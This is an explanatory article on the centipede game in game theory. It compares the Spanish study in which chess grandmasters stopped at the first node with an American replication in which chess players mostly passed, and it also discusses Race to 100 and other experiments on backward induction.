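# Chess masters, backward induction and early exit in the centipede game

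## What is the centipede game, and why does backward induction say to stop at once?

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. Stopping ends the game and gives the player who stops the larger share of a pot of money. Passing makes the pot grow and gives the other player the next choice. Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which means working out what the player with the last choice would do and then reasoning back to the first choice. Backward induction implies that the first player should stop immediately, although both players would earn far more by passing for a while. Most people who play the game in laboratories do not stop on the first move. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that chess grandmasters do. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the experiment with other chess players in *Checkmate*,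 a working paper that became a journal article in 2011, and found that those players did not.

### The six-node game

A node is a point at which one player must choose whether to stop or pass. Both chess studies used a version with six nodes, and *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) describes its payoffs. The pot starts at $5 and doubles with every pass. Whoever stops takes 80 percent of the pot, and the other player gets 20 percent. The first player chooses at nodes 1, 3 and 5, and the second player at nodes 2, 4 and 6. If the second player passes at node 6, the pot doubles once more, the game ends, and the first player gets the 80 percent.

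| Game ends at | Who stops | Pot | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | First player | $5 | $4 | $1 |
| Node 2 | Second player | $10 | $2 | $8 |
| Node 3 | First player | $20 | $16 | $4 |
| Node 4 | Second player | $40 | $8 | $32 |
| Node 5 | First player | $80 | $64 | $16 |
| Node 6 | Second player | $160 | $32 | $128 |
| After node 6 | Nobody | $320 | $256 | $64 |

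Whether a player gains by passing depends on the other player's next move. At node 1 the first player can stop and take $4. If the first player passes, they get $2 if the second player stops at node 2, but can collect $16 at node 3 if the second player passes too. At each of the first five nodes, passing halves the player's money if the opponent stops next and makes four times as much available if the opponent passes. Nobody moves after node 6, so the second player simply chooses there between $128 for stopping and $64 for passing.

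### From node 6 back to node 1

Backward induction begins at node 6 because the second player, who moves there, doesn't have to guess what the opponent will do next. Stopping pays $128 and passing pays $64, so the second player stops.

The first player, choosing at node 5, can foresee this. Passing would not lead to the $256 at the end of the game, because the second player would stop at node 6 and leave the first player with $32. Stopping at node 5 pays the first player $64, so the first player stops there.

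At node 4, the second player gets $32 by stopping but only $16 by passing, because the first player will stop at node 5. Stopping is also better at each earlier node. The first player gets $16 rather than $8 at node 3, the second player gets $8 rather than $4 at node 2, and the first player gets $4 rather than $2 at node 1. The game therefore ends on the first move, with $4 for the first player and $1 for the second. Game theorists call this collapse of cooperation, from the last round back to the first, unravelling.

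The game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to plan to stop at every node. A strategy is a complete plan, with a choice for every node at which the player might have to move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Subgame perfection, a stricter condition introduced by the economist Reinhard Selten, requires the strategies to be best replies to each other from every node on, including nodes that the players never reach. This rules out plans that seem sensible only because nobody ever has to carry them out.

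Even without the stricter condition, every Nash equilibrium of the game ends at node 1. Suppose two plans led to a stop at a later node. The player who passed just before that stop would get half of what stopping would have paid, and so would have a reason to change plan. If both plans were instead to pass throughout, the second player could gain $64 by stopping at node 6.

The derivation assumes that each player cares only about his or her own money. It also makes assumptions about what the players know, and these assumptions get stronger with each step back. At node 6 the second player only has to be rational, which here means preferring the larger of two sums. At node 5 the first player must also know that the second player is rational. At node 4 the second player must know that the first player knows this. By node 1 the argument requires five layers of such knowledge, and longer games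 require more. Theorists therefore usually assume common knowledge of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They disagree about whether even this implies that a player will stop at node 1.

### Rosenthal's game and the paradox

Rosenthal introduced the game in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981) to argue against its backward-induction solution. He held that a player should assign probabilities to an opponent's later moves before reasoning backwards.

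Rosenthal first described a simpler choice he had put to people. Player 1 can take a sure sum or let Player 2 choose between two outcomes. In one, both get nothing, and in the other, Player 1 gets $1 million and Player 2 gets $1. A Player 2 who prefers $1 to nothing will choose the second outcome, so by backward induction Player 1 should turn down any sure sum below $1 million. Rosenthal told his respondents that Player 2 was very sensible and that both players would stay anonymous, but they still said they would settle for less than $1 million. He concluded that when the stakes are high enough, people do not completely rely on others to act in their own interest.

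Rosenthal used his centipede game to show that a small doubt about later play can change the best move much earlier. He kept backward induction but dropped the assumption of error-free play, supposing instead that players usually make the better choice, and do so more reliably when more is at stake. At the last node of his version, stopping is better by one unit, and he put the chance of a stop there at 90 percent, leaving a 10 percent chance that the player passes by mistake. The player one node earlier can have 8 units by stopping and can expect 7.3 by passing. Stopping is now better by only 0.7 of a unit, so the chance of a stop falls to 78 percent. One node earlier still, the comparison is 9 units against roughly 8.7. The advantage of stopping keeps shrinking as the calculation moves back, and passing becomes certain before it reaches the first node.

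Rosenthal's larger aim was to address Selten's chain-store paradox, in which a chain with branches in 20 towns faces one possible competitor in each town, one after another. Under backward induction, every competitor enters and the chain never fights back, but most people would expect a few early price wars to scare off the rest. Rosenthal saw the same structure in both games. The name "centipede" came later. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who used it in 1987 for a version with 100 nodes.

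Theorists call the game a paradox of backward induction because of how much the players forgo by stopping at once. The first player receives $4 and the second $1, when passing to the end would pay them $256 and $64. Every outcome from node 3 onwards also gives both players more than the equilibrium does. Both therefore gain from getting that far, but their interests then conflict over who will stop, and the rules give them no way to make a binding promise to pass. Robert Aumann, a game theorist whom Levitt and colleagues quote, thought most people would respond that "if this is rationality, they want none of it."

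### What ordinary players do

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) ran the first laboratory test of the game, reported in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. According to Levitt and colleagues, they chose the game because they expected Nash equilibrium to predict play badly.

Their subjects were 138 undergraduates from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Pasadena City College, in seven sessions. According to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), a report in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, the students played for cash over a computer network, kept the role of first or second player all session, and never met the same opponent twice. Most played ten games. Westveld and Hoff (2018), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, add that the experimenters read out the instructions, ran a practice session and set a quiz on the rules, but gave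 no hints about good strategy. Misunderstanding of the rules is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

In the four-node version, stopping at node 1 paid the first player 40 cents and the second player 10 cents. The total doubled with each pass, and if nobody stopped, the first player received $6.40 and the second $1.60. In one session, all these payoffs were four times as large. The six-node version started from the same 40 cents and continued the doubling for two more nodes. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) reproduces its payoffs, which are one-tenth of those in the table above.

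Researchers usually summarize such an experiment by the first-node stopping rate, the share of games that the first player ends at the first choice. Backward induction implies a rate of 100 percent. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, gives McKelvey and Palfrey's rates as 7 percent in the four-node game, 1 percent in the six-node game and 15 percent in the high-stakes session. Most of the four-node games ended at node 2 or 3. Some second players passed at node 4, the last move, and received $1.60 instead of $3.20. Of the 138 students, one stopped at every opportunity and nine never stopped.

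The opening round is especially useful because nobody had yet learned from earlier opponents. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010), in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games*, report that no first player stopped at node 1 in either version that round. Games ended most often at node 3 in the four-node version (38 percent) and at node 5 in the six-node version (34 percent). *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) gives the full distribution of end points for the round's 29 six-node games, from which the stopping rate at each node can be calculated.

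| Game ended at | Games | Stopping rate among players who reached the node |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| Node 2 | 3 | 10% |
| Node 3 | 3 | 12% |
| Node 4 | 9 | 39% |
| Node 5 | 10 | 71% |
| Node 6 | 3 | 75% |
| Nobody stopped | 1 | – |

Few of these students stopped while the pot was small, and most of those who reached node 5 or 6 did stop, though few games got that far (only four reached node 6). It looks as if the students reasoned backward only a step or two from the end, but players who expected their opponents to pass for a while would produce the same figures. Given where the games ended, first players earned an average of about $3.86 a game and second players about $3.21, compared with 40 cents and 10 cents in equilibrium.

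Players moved somewhat closer to the theory as they gained experience. In the four-node games, Westveld and Hoff found that play ended about 0.07 of a node earlier with each game, or a little over half a node earlier across a session of ten. They shuffled the order of the games a thousand times, and no shuffle produced so strong a trend. The change is still small, given that most games end at node 2 or 3. Later experimenters have varied the length of the game, the payoffs, the number of players and the kind of players, and Hu and colleagues count the departure from equilibrium among the results that have replicated extensively.

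### Why chess players?

A low stopping rate at the first node does not show why people pass. Levitt and colleagues list several possible reasons. Players may dislike wasting the surplus, or they may care about fairness or about the other person. They may expect enough opponents to pass, out of kindness or by mistake, to make passing profitable. Or they may fail to reason backwards.

Expert chess players seemed like ideal subjects because they spend years working out how an opponent will reply to each move and how they would then respond. Palacios-Huerta and Volij called backward induction "second nature" to them. If they also pass, an inability to look ahead is unlikely to be the reason.

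Chess also has a public measure of skill, the Elo rating, which chess federations calculate from each player's past results. Comparing two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other. A strong club player is rated about 1,800. International Master, the second-highest title, usually goes with a rating above 2,400, and grandmaster, the highest, with one above 2,500. Researchers could therefore test whether stronger players stop at node 1 more often.

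## What did the 2009 study of chess masters find?

*Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) reported two experiments. In the first, pairs of chess players at tournaments played the centipede game once. The first player stopped at node 1 in 69 percent of the games, and every grandmaster who moved first did so. In the second, chess players and students played repeatedly in a laboratory, sometimes within their own group and sometimes against the other. The laboratory games help explain the tournament results because they show how the same kind of player behaves against different opponents.

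### The tournament games

Palacios-Huerta and Volij ran the six-node game at chess tournaments in Spain, including Benasque, León and Sestao. According to Levitt and colleagues, who later copied the procedure, the players were told that they would play only once and knew that their opponents were also chess players. Economists call this an artefactual field experiment, in which experimenters use an artificial game but recruit people with relevant experience from outside the laboratory.

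Because each person played once, nobody could learn from earlier opponents or build a reputation for passing. The choice at node 1 therefore reflects what players had worked out or assumed before they saw anyone else play, including what they knew about the opponent. Someone who can reason backwards may still pass if they doubt the opponent will do so too, though that doubt should be small between two chess players.

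The published data cover 211 pairs. Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a set of econometrics teaching notes, sorts them by the first player's title. Federation Master is the title below International Master. The figure for everyone else comes from subtraction. Sixty-nine percent of 211 games is 145 or 146, and players with the three main titles account for 59 of those, which leaves 86 or 87.

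| First player | Average Elo rating | Games | Stopped at node 1 | First-node stopping rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2,513 | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| International Master | 2,412 | 29 | 22 | 76% |
| Federation Master | 2,324 | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Everyone else | 2,145 | 141 | 86 or 87 | 61–62% |
| All | 2,239 | 211 | 145 or 146 | 69% |

The bottom group consists of 130 players with no title, ten with women's titles and one Candidate Master. It makes up two-thirds of the sample, so the overall figure of 69 percent mostly reflects the choices of strong amateurs. Among the 70 first players with one of the three main titles, 84 percent stopped.

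Players with higher titles stopped more often, but only the difference between grandmasters and International Masters is clearly more than chance. Causal Methods compares these two groups and gets a p-value of 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if both had the same underlying rate. The same test shows no clear difference between International Masters and Federation Masters (p = 0.85). International Masters stopped about 14 percentage points more often than the bottom group, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

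Titles are also a rough guide to strength. One International Master rated 2,487 passed at node 1, while seven grandmasters with lower ratings all stopped. The average gap between International Masters and grandmasters is only about 100 points. If skill at looking ahead were all that mattered, it would be odd for a gap of that size to result in no grandmaster passing at node 1.

The sample of 26 grandmasters is too small to establish that grandmasters never pass. If grandmasters in general stopped 90 percent of the time, a sample of that size would contain no exceptions about once in 15 tries. But a group that usually passed would almost never produce 26 stops in a row, so the contrary result that Levitt and colleagues obtained needs some explanation other than luck.

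When the first player held one of the three main titles, every game that got past node 1 ended by node 3. Eleven first players, all International or Federation Masters, passed at node 1. In eight of those games the opponent stopped at node 2, leaving the first player with $2. In the other three the opponent passed, and the first player stopped at node 3 and took $16. The eleven still averaged $5.82, more than the $4 they had turned down. In McKelvey and Palfrey's opening round, only about one second player in ten stopped at node 2, compared with eight of eleven here.

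Of the 26 grandmasters who moved first, 22 played someone with no title, rated between 2,005 and 2,248. Two played Federation Masters and two played other grandmasters. The data therefore contain almost no evidence about how grandmasters play against each other. The grandmasters stopped mostly against ordinary tournament players, who themselves passed in nearly four games out of ten when they moved first.

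### How students played the same game once

Palacios-Huerta and Volij also had students at the University of the Basque Country play one game each. Only 7.5 percent of these games ended at node 1, and the most common end point was node 3, with 35 percent. These results are close to McKelvey and Palfrey's, so the difference between the chess players and the students was not due to an unusually trusting group of students.

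Most of the difference between students and grandmasters already appears among serious tournament players who hold none of the main chess titles. The first-node stopping rate is 7.5 percent for students and just over 60 percent for these players. The rate for grandmasters is a little under 40 points higher still.

The chess players may have ended the game early because they could reason backwards, or because of something else tournament players share, such as a taste for winning or different expectations about what other tournament players will do. People choose to take up competitive chess, and those who do may have differed from students even before they learned to calculate moves ahead. The tournament games cannot separate these explanations, because every chess player in them faced another chess player.

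### The laboratory games

The laboratory experiment addressed this problem by pairing students with students, chess players with chess players, and students with chess players. Everyone played ten games, and the experimenters randomly assigned new opponents along the way.

Pairs of students rarely reached the equilibrium outcome, even with practice. Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013), a blog post about the study, reports that 3 percent of student games ended at node 1. By contrast, Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that pairs of chess players quickly converged on stopping at node 1.

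The games between the two groups are the most informative. When students faced chess players, the game ended at node 1 about ten times as often as when students faced each other, or roughly 30 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. These were ordinary students with no special training in looking ahead, and the payoffs were the same. Levitt and colleagues note that the chess players stopped at node 1 less often against students than against one another.

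This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop early simply because they are good at backward induction. The chess players and the students both responded to who their opponent was, which doesn't change a player's own ability to reason backwards.

### The explanation from beliefs

Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that whether a game ends immediately depends more on how rational the player is, and how rational the player thinks the opponent is, than on "altruism or other forms of social preferences", meaning any concern for the other player's payoff as well as one's own. On this view, students pass against students because neither can count on the other to reason the game through, while chess players stop against each other because they expect each other to do so.

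Palacios-Huerta and Volij argued that chess players don't have even the small doubt about one another that, in theory, is enough to make passing sensible. McKelvey and Palfrey had explained their results by supposing that about 5 percent of players pass at every node, that everyone knows this, and that people sometimes make mistakes. A selfish player then has a reason to pass early on, since the opponent might be one of the 5 percent and let the pot grow, or might be another selfish player passing for the same reason. A few generous people can therefore lead many selfish ones to pass until late in the game.

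The study's own tournament data only partly fit that argument. If rationality had been common knowledge among all the players, and they had cared only about money, nobody should have passed. Yet nearly 40 percent of the players without one of the three main titles did, as did about a quarter of the International and Federation Masters. The strict version of the argument could apply only to the grandmasters, but most of them faced opponents from the group that passed most often. The grandmasters may have expected those opponents to stop without being certain that everyone was rational and that everyone else was certain of it.

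A player has reason to stop at node 1 if they think the opponent will very probably stop at node 2, which requires far less than common knowledge. That expectation could come from a long chain of reasoning about what each player knows, or from a belief that chess players are competitive and will take the money. Both lead to the same move, so a player's reasoning can't be inferred from their choice at node 1.

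### How far the student games rule out generosity

The case against social preferences rests mainly on the students who faced chess players, and the payoffs show how strong a preference it can rule out. If the first player passes at node 1 and the opponent stops at node 2, the first player gets $2 instead of $4, and the opponent gets $8 instead of $1. Passing then costs the first player $2 and gains the opponent $7. A first player who values an extra dollar for the opponent at more than about 29 cents of their own money will therefore pass even if certain that the opponent will stop next.

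The same threshold applies at every later node because all the payoffs grow in proportion. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) restates a matching figure from McKelvey and Palfrey: a player who gives a weight of 2/9 to the opponent's payoff and 7/9 to their own will always pass.

A student who was this generous to everybody would pass as readily against a chess player as against another student. But students stopped immediately in about 30 percent of games against chess players, compared with about 3 percent against other students. The kind of opponent therefore made the difference in roughly a quarter of the games, which a fixed level of generosity can't explain. Students still passed at node 1 in the other 70 percent of games against chess players. Some of them may have been generous, while others may have expected the chess player to pass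 or may not have thought the game through. The experiment doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

Both students and chess players stopped sooner against chess players than against students. Generosity could explain this only if both groups were kinder to students, which is possible, since students may seem to need the money more. Loyalty to one's own group would not explain it, because chess players would then have passed more against other chess players. Players' beliefs about their opponents explain both results without assuming that either group was kinder to students.

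Learning is a more serious complication. The students played ten games, and a student who passes to a chess player and gets $2 learns something about how chess players play. After two or three such games, the student may start stopping at node 1 without any theory about the opponent's rationality. The choice would still depend on beliefs, as Palacios-Huerta and Volij hold, but these would be beliefs about how these opponents behave, learned from experience. An average over ten games combines this effect with whatever the students expected of chess players at the outset. The single-game tournament experiment avoids the problem, but it included no students.

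### Tests of beliefs in other games

Later experimenters have tested the role of beliefs in settings where generosity matters less or is easier to detect. Rampal (2016), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, used a game where players cannot gain by cooperating. Two people take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second mover can always win by making the two players' moves in each round add up to four, for example by taking three items after the first mover takes one.

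Before each game, both players said whether they preferred to go first or second, and a random draw decided whose preference applied. Winning as second mover paid 200 units of experimental money, winning as first mover paid 500, and losing paid 50. A player who knew the winning strategy could go second and be sure of 200, or go first and hope the opponent made a mistake. Going first is the better bet for anyone who thinks the chance of a mistake is more than one in three.

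Rampal gave 74 people at Ohio State University twelve rounds of practice and then mixed them with 80 newcomers. The experienced players were significantly more likely to gamble on going first when they knew their opponent was a newcomer. Against one another, they tended to choose the safe option. In a second version, with 13 items, nobody told them how experienced their opponent was, but they could watch that person play against a computer that never made mistakes. They gambled more often against opponents who had lost to the computer.

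Rampal regards this as confirmation of the 2009 result, and it does support an important part of that result, which is that people who know the backward-induction solution will abandon it when they think their opponent doesn't know it. They can't be doing so out of kindness here, because they hope to profit from the opponent's error. But passing at node 1 of the centipede game can make both players richer, so the motives Rampal excluded could still influence play there alongside beliefs.

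Iriberri and colleagues looked for those motives directly. They pointed out that the usual centipede game, in which the pot grows, is poorly suited to telling them apart, because a generous player and a selfish player who expects the opponent to pass will both pass. They therefore had people play 16 versions, in which the pot grew, stayed the same, shrank, or went up and down. A player who wants to maximize the pair's combined payoff should pass when the pot is growing and stop at once when it is shrinking.

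In these games, mistakes and doubts about how far opponents reason explained most of the departure from equilibrium, while concern for the other player's payoff explained very little. This agrees with what Palacios-Huerta and Volij said about social preferences, although the subjects and games were different. But in a 2017 experiment, Healy asked players how much they valued each outcome and what they expected the opponent to do, and found that social preferences did play a part. Iriberri and colleagues reply that Healy used only games in which the total payoff grows, which seem to bring out altruism more strongly. The chess players at Benasque, León and Sestao also played a game of that kind.

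## What happened when the experiment was repeated?

Levitt and colleagues repeated the tournament experiment in the United States in 2008 and got nearly the opposite result. The first player stopped at node 1 in 3.9 percent of the games, compared with 69 percent in Spain, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first stopped there. The same people also played Race to 100, a counting game that tests backward induction without involving trust or generosity, so the experimenters could check whether players passed because they were bad at reasoning backwards. The players who reasoned best in Race to 100 also passed in the centipede game.

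### The American tournaments

The 206 players came from the Chicago Open in Wheeling, Illinois, and the World Open in Philadelphia. They included 26 grandmasters, 20 International Masters and 61 players with a lower master title. The other 99 had no title, and about half of them were rated below 2,000. Strong players at these tournaments win a few hundred dollars on average, which roughly covers the entrance fee, so the experiment paid much better per hour than the tournaments did.

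At each tournament the experimenters rented two hotel conference rooms and put the players in each pair in different rooms. Neither player knew who the other was. Each learned that someone in another room was getting the same instructions, and given the setting they probably assumed that this was another chess player. The experimenters relayed the players' choices by instant message so that nobody could collude. They assigned the roles at random, except that they made grandmasters at the Chicago Open more likely to move first, to be sure of seeing them make at least one choice.

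Each pair played one centipede game, with the same six nodes and payoffs as in Spain, and two versions of Race to 100. The order was random. The players kept the same opponent and role throughout, but didn't know at the start that more games would follow.

Unlike in the Spanish experiment, the Americans played several games with the same partner, which could have encouraged them to pass. The pairs that started with the centipede game had not played together before and did not expect to play together again, yet they stopped at node 1 in only 1.9 percent of games. The extra games therefore can't explain why the Americans passed.

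### How long the players kept passing

One pair left before playing the centipede game, so 102 games remain. The table compares the chess players with the students in McKelvey and Palfrey's opening round.

| Node | Chess players who stopped | Stopping rate | Grandmasters who stopped | Students' stopping rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 102 | 4% | 0 of 16 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 of 98 | 10% | 1 of 9 | 10% |
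| 3 | 17 of 88 | 19% | 1 of 15 | 12% |
| 4 | 25 of 71 | 35% | 0 of 7 | 39% |
| 5 | 27 of 46 | 59% | 7 of 11 | 71% |
| 6 | 12 of 19 | 63% | 2 of 2 | 75% |

The two sets of rates are close at every node, so years of tournament chess seem to have made no difference to how these people played. Chess strength within the group didn't matter much at node 1 either. The four players who stopped there were two masters and two people without titles, while all 12 International Masters who moved first passed.

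None of the 16 grandmasters in the American sample stopped at node 1, but 16 is too few to show that grandmasters never do. A group that stopped 17 percent of the time would produce no stops in 16 games about once in 20 tries. In Spain, however, all 26 grandmasters who moved first had stopped. If grandmasters in the two countries had been equally inclined to stop, a split this complete would occur by chance less than once in a hundred billion tries. A different mix of strong and weak players can't explain the gap between the studies, since stopping at node 1 was rare at every skill level in the American sample and common at every level in the Spanish one.

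First players who passed at node 1 earned an average of $44.85, compared with the $4 they would have received by stopping. Much of that money came from the seven games in which nobody stopped and the first player collected $256. If the second player had stopped at node 6 in all seven, the average would still have been about $29. According to Levitt and colleagues, at every node except the last, passing earned more on average than stopping because opponents passed so often.

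The seven second players who passed at node 6 are the hardest to explain. They were 37 percent of those who got that far, and each accepted $64 instead of $128. Node 6 is the last node, so no belief about the opponent could make passing profitable. These players may have wanted to repay an opponent who had already passed three times. They may have cared about the other player's money in general, since giving up $64 raises the first player's payment by $224. Or they may have misunderstood the game. The results fit all three explanations. The 19 people who chose at node 6 were also an unusual group, because the game gets there only if both players have passed every time. A random sample of chess players might well have passed less often at that node.

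One grandmaster volunteered that he would stop against an enemy who would use the money to hurt him, then added, "But this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue." His game reached the final node. He didn't know who this "friend" was, only that he was probably another player at the tournament. Levitt and colleagues connect the remark with cooperative customs in tournament chess. One comment doesn't establish why the other players passed, but this grandmaster had clearly thought about what would make him stop, and he explained his choice in terms of trust.

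### Race to 100 and its solution

The centipede results alone don't show whether the chess players missed the backward-induction argument or saw it and passed anyway. The game Race to 100 helps separate these explanations. Two players take turns adding a number to a running total that starts at zero. Whoever makes the total exactly 100 wins $10, and the loser gets nothing. Players may add any whole number from 1 to 9 in one version and from 1 to 10 in the other.

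You solve the game by working back from 100. In the version with numbers from 1 to 9, if you bring the total to 90, your opponent must raise it to between 91 and 99, and you can then reach 100. Whoever gets to 90 can therefore win, so 90 becomes the new target. By the same argument, whoever gets to 80 can get to 90. Repeating the step gives the key numbers 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10.

The second player can always bring the total to 10, which the first player can't reach on the opening move. If the first player opens with 7, for example, the second adds 3. The second player then wins by answering each number with 10 minus that number.

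In the other version, a player can always answer the opponent's number so that the two add up to 11, so the key numbers are 11 apart. Counting down from 100, they are 89, 78, 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1. Now the first player can win by opening with 1 and then answering every number with 11 minus that number.

The prize is $10 however the game goes, and one player's gain is the other's loss. With no growing pot to protect, trust has no role. Beliefs about the opponent don't matter either, because a player who has reached a key number can win however the opponent plays. Losing on purpose costs a player $10 and gives the opponent $10, so only someone who values the opponent's money more than their own would do it. Much weaker generosity is enough to make a player pass in the centipede game.

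The race requires about ten steps of reasoning, whereas similar games in earlier experiments required four or six. But Levitt and colleagues concede that it is not strictly a test of backward induction. Players need to plan only their own moves and never have to work out which move is best for the opponent. In the centipede game, every step back depends on predicting what a self-interested opponent would choose. Someone could excel at the race without thinking to apply the same method to another person's motives.

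### How well the chess players reasoned

Levitt and colleagues counted a game as solved from the point where one player reached a key number and then hit every later one, so a lucky first choice was not enough. By this measure, 57.3 percent of pairs solved the 1-to-9 version at the earliest possible point, the number 10, but only 12.6 percent solved the 1-to-10 version at its earliest point, the number 1. Nearly two-thirds of the 1-to-10 games remained unsolved until the total reached 78 or 89.

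The two versions have the same logic, so such a large drop is surprising among people who calculate for a living or as a serious hobby. Round numbers probably helped. A player who keeps losing to someone who lands on 60, 70 and 80 gets a strong hint about the winning strategy, which is harder to spot from 56, 67 and 78. Experience with the easier version helped with the harder one. Among pairs that had already played to 100 in steps of 1 to 9, 29 percent solved the 1-to-10 version by its second key number, compared with 14 percent of pairs that played the 1-to-10 version first.

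Grandmasters did somewhat better than the rest. At their first chance, they solved the 1-to-9 version half the time, compared with about 38 percent for everyone else, and the 1-to-10 version a fifth of the time, compared with about 8 percent. These figures are based on 16 and 25 chances, and the difference for the 1-to-10 version is significant only at the 10 percent level. Many strong players did not solve an unfamiliar game on sight.

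Pairs that played the centipede game first solved the 1-to-10 race on the opening move 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for pairs that started with a race. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the centipede game put players in a cooperative frame of mind and kept them from seeing the race as a problem to solve backwards. They also mention that the players may just have been tired. If the first explanation is right, some people who can reason backwards don't try to when they see a game as a chance to cooperate.

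### The same people in both games

Everyone played both kinds of game, so Levitt and colleagues could group the players by how well they did in the races and then look at how each group played the centipede game. The counts below are calculated from the stopping rates they give for each group. The "last key number" is 90 in one version of the race and 89 in the other.

| Performance in Race to 100 | Players | Stopped at node 1 | Stopped at node 2 | Stopped at nodes 3 to 6 |
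|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes in either version | 15 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Some mistakes, but solved one version at the first move or both before the last key number | 66 | 0 of 17 | 5 of 47 | 32 of 66 (48%) |
| Solved one version before the last key number | 36 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 15 | 21 of 43 (49%) |
| Solved neither before the last key number | 87 | 2 of 55 | 2 of 31 | 24 of 98 (24%) |

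The 15 flawless reasoners had ten chances to stop at node 1 and never did. Over the whole game, they stopped at 17 percent of the nodes where they had a choice, according to the paper's text, though the counts in its table (five stops in 32 choices) give just under 16 percent. Two of them reached node 6, the last node, and both passed, although choosing well there requires no backward induction.

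All ten people passed at node 1, which is enough to rule out the claim that skilled reasoners stop there as often as the chess players in Spain did. If that claim were true, ten passes in a row would happen about once in 120,000 tries. But ten people are too few to show that skilled reasoners practically never stop at node 1, since a group with a true stopping rate of 26 percent would still produce ten straight passes one time in 20. None of the 17 first players in the next-best group stopped either, and with all 27 people counted, a true rate above about 10 percent is unlikely.

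The "flawless" label also calls for some caution. Players counted as flawless if they made a winning move whenever one was available. In the 1-to-9 version, a first player facing a perfect opponent never gets that chance, so some first players may have earned the label in the 1-to-10 version alone. However, the 1-to-10 version is harder, and solving it from the opening move is good evidence of skill.

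In the published version of the study, Levitt and colleagues go further and report "no systematic within-subject relationship" between choices in the two kinds of game. This is fair at node 1, because hardly anyone stopped there, but it is less clearly right from node 3 on. Players with middling results in the races stopped about half the time, twice as often as those who did worst, and the gap appears at each of the four nodes. So up to a point, better reasoning did go with earlier stopping. The flawless players were an exception, stopping as rarely as the weakest ones, but they made only 17 choices at these nodes. If they really tended to stop as often as the middle groups, so few stops would still occur by chance about once in 30 tries, and even that figure assumes that choices by the same person are independent. The later nodes are therefore weak evidence that reasoning ability and stopping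 are unrelated.

Choices at node 1 are enough to make the case against using the centipede game as a test of reasoning. Someone who is good at reasoning backwards may still pass there, as all the flawless players did. An experimenter who scored them on backward induction by that choice would have given them all zero. The four players who stopped at node 1 all came from the two weaker groups, so stopping was no sign of skill here either, though with only four people this could easily be chance.

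The American results also weaken the claim by Palacios-Huerta and Volij that chess players stop because backward induction is second nature to them. Many of the American players could do backward induction and still passed.

### One replication, of half the original study

Levitt and colleagues describe their centipede game as a direct replication of the Spanish tournament experiment. They did not repeat the laboratory experiment with students, which provided the original study's best evidence that beliefs about the opponent matter. The American games neither confirm nor contradict that evidence, because every player faced another chess player.

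There appears to be only one direct replication of the tournament experiment with chess players, the American one, and none of the laboratory experiment. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists the works that cite Palacios-Huerta and Volij and those that cite Levitt and colleagues. As of January 2026, neither list included a title that indicated another replication. Hu and colleagues, who reviewed centipede experiments with different kinds of subjects in 2025, also name only these two studies with chess players. An unpublished attempt could be missing from both the lists and the review. Other researchers can recheck the American analysis using the public data and code in *Replication data for: Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2011).

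Centipede game experiments have also been repeated with students. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), for instance, describes a rerun of the 1992 experiment followed by a series of small changes to the game. Such studies confirm or refine what is known about ordinary players, but they can't show which of the two chess studies is more typical of chess players.

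The closest thing to a third chess study is *GO figure* (Baghestanian and Frey, 2016), which tested professional Go players recruited at an international Go competition. Each player played several games once each, including the centipede game. In a blog post about the results, *Paper on Go experts in Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2015), Frey reports that players with a higher Go ranking cooperated less, while players who were better at logic puzzles cooperated more.

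The first of these results resembles the Spanish one, where the players with the highest titles stopped most often. The second fits poorly with the idea that sharper reasoning by itself leads people to stop, and in that respect it is closer to the American data. Both are correlations across a mixed set of games, so they are of little use for estimating how often a Go professional would stop at node 1. They do suggest that "skill" may combine two things with opposite effects on stopping, which a chess title would not separate.

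The two research teams had already disagreed over a similar question. Palacios-Huerta and Volij had reported that professionals bring their skill into laboratory games of minimax play, where each player tries to limit the most that an opponent can gain. FORRT's *Experientia Docet*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that finding, again with Levitt as lead author. The atlas records the attempt as a failure, with little evidence that real-world experience transfers to the laboratory.

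## Why did the two studies disagree, and does chess skill carry over?

Nobody has established why the chess players in Spain stopped at node 1 while those in the United States passed. Chance can't explain the gap. The American sessions included extra games, but these can't explain it either, and no experimenter has tested any other difference between the studies. The most plausible explanation is that the two groups had different expectations of their opponents, but neither study measured those expectations. Research on how chess players think gives little support to the claim that backward induction comes naturally to them.

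### How unlikely the gap is

Across the two studies, 42 grandmasters moved first. All 26 who played in Spain stopped at node 1, and none of the other 16 did. If grandmasters in the two countries were equally inclined to stop, the chance that the 26 who stopped would be exactly the 26 in Spain is about one in 167 billion, because there are about 167 billion ways to pick 26 people out of 42.

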